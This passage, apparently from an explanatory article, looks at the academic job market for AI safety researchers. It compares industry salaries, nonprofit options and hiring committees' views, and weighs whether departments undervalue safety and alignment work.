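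Competition for academic jobs is also increasing. The number of computer science doctorates rose by 16.1% in 2025 at the departments whose degrees CRA tracks, while the number of assistant professors fell. Many good candidates will get no offers whatever they study, so a safety researcher who gets none in 2026 might have done no better with a thesis on computer vision.

### What companies offer

Pay is the obvious attraction of industry jobs. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reported in June 2025 that technology companies were paying new AI-related PhD graduates high six-figure and even seven-figure salaries. A million-dollar job would pay about eight times what Harvey Mudd College offers an assistant professor of AI for nine months' work. The gap would be smaller at research universities, which often pay more and let professors earn extra in the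 summer.

Those salaries are probably not typical. Transformer puts the average stipend for a computer science doctoral student at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. If the stipend is $40,000, the most the Future of Life Institute's 2022 fellowship would pay, the median salary is about $200,000. That figure may leave out company shares, which can be worth more than the salary, or only a few graduates may get the offers Sternlicht describes. Most people who leave may not become millionaires in their first year, but a new professor could still expect a large pay rise by leaving.

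Money isn't the main reason some candidates turn down faculty jobs, so a higher salary might not change their minds. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Rowan Zellers, who is not known as a safety researcher, describes turning down every academic offer after a full job search. The two main reasons were that OpenAI seemed the best place to do the research and that San Francisco suited both Zellers and a partner.

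Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the most advanced systems. But Transformer reports that access to models varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do. A safety researcher who needs to examine the training of the newest model may have to join a company, whereas Casper can do much of his work on models that anyone can download.

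Safety researchers also have a third option that most computer scientists don't. They can work on safety full time at nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, without teaching undergraduates or facing a tenure decision. Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into nonprofits, universities and individuals working on advanced AI since January 2024, by Transformer's count. Researchers who expect human-level AI within a few years also have less reason to start a job with a tenure decision six years away.

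Few people leave for industry once they become professors, so companies compete with universities mainly for people finishing a doctorate or postdoc. A department that loses a candidate at that stage also loses the students the candidate would have trained. When *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination* appeared in January 2023, Krueger was supervising seven doctoral students at Cambridge, some of whom could become professors.

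### Do departments undervalue safety work?

One view is that being known for safety work makes it harder to get hired as a professor. Krueger's and Saphra's memories of suspicion support this view, as does the near absence of alignment from job advertisements. Funding may add to the difficulty, because hiring committees care whether a candidate can win grants, and Transformer reports that federal agencies have limited interest in funding alignment research. A department could therefore admire an alignment researcher's work but still hire someone whose students the government would fund.

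But MIT hired Hadfield-Menell as an alignment researcher before ChatGPT made the subject popular, and Krueger got jobs at two universities while talking openly about extinction. The suspicion that he and Saphra describe also seems to have eased since then. The clearest sign that departments undervalue safety work would be safety researchers getting hired less often than equally strong candidates in other areas, but nobody has published that comparison.

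Another view is that departments reward safety work under other names. In *Tenure-Track Faculty Positions in Computer Science*, McGill University expresses particular interest in people who work on the "security, privacy, robustness, or reliability" of AI. Casper's research on tampering would fit that description well, as would parts of Jin's. The table of professors supports this view more than the first, since several of the people listed do work that a committee could value without caring about AI risk.

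This view applies only to safety research that also belongs to an established field. Someone who tests whether safeguards survive an attack can apply as a security researcher, but someone who studies how people could oversee a system much more intelligent than themselves, with no experiments and few theorems, has no established area to apply under. Departments may be rewarding the security researcher for solving a familiar kind of problem, and might do so just as much if the work had nothing to do with safety.

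The third view is that strong candidates choose companies. Pay and the jobs that new PhDs take are consistent with this, as is the fact that posts most often go unfilled because candidates turn down offers. But companies also recruit researchers in computer vision and databases, and departments still hire in those fields. Industry could explain a particular shortage of safety professors only if it attracted safety researchers more strongly than others. That seems plausible, since they can also work at nonprofits and many feel that the problem is urgent, but no survey separates them from other AI graduates. Some may even prefer universities because they don't trust the companies.

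The second view has the best support for research that resembles security, robustness or interpretability, and the first is more likely to be right about theoretical and speculative alignment work. Industry probably reduces the supply of both kinds of candidates. A security-minded researcher might get three faculty offers and still join a company, while an alignment theorist might apply to 20 departments and get no interviews. Neither would appear on a list of new professors. To hire them, a department would need to make the security researcher a better offer and have a hiring committee more sympathetic to the theorist's work.
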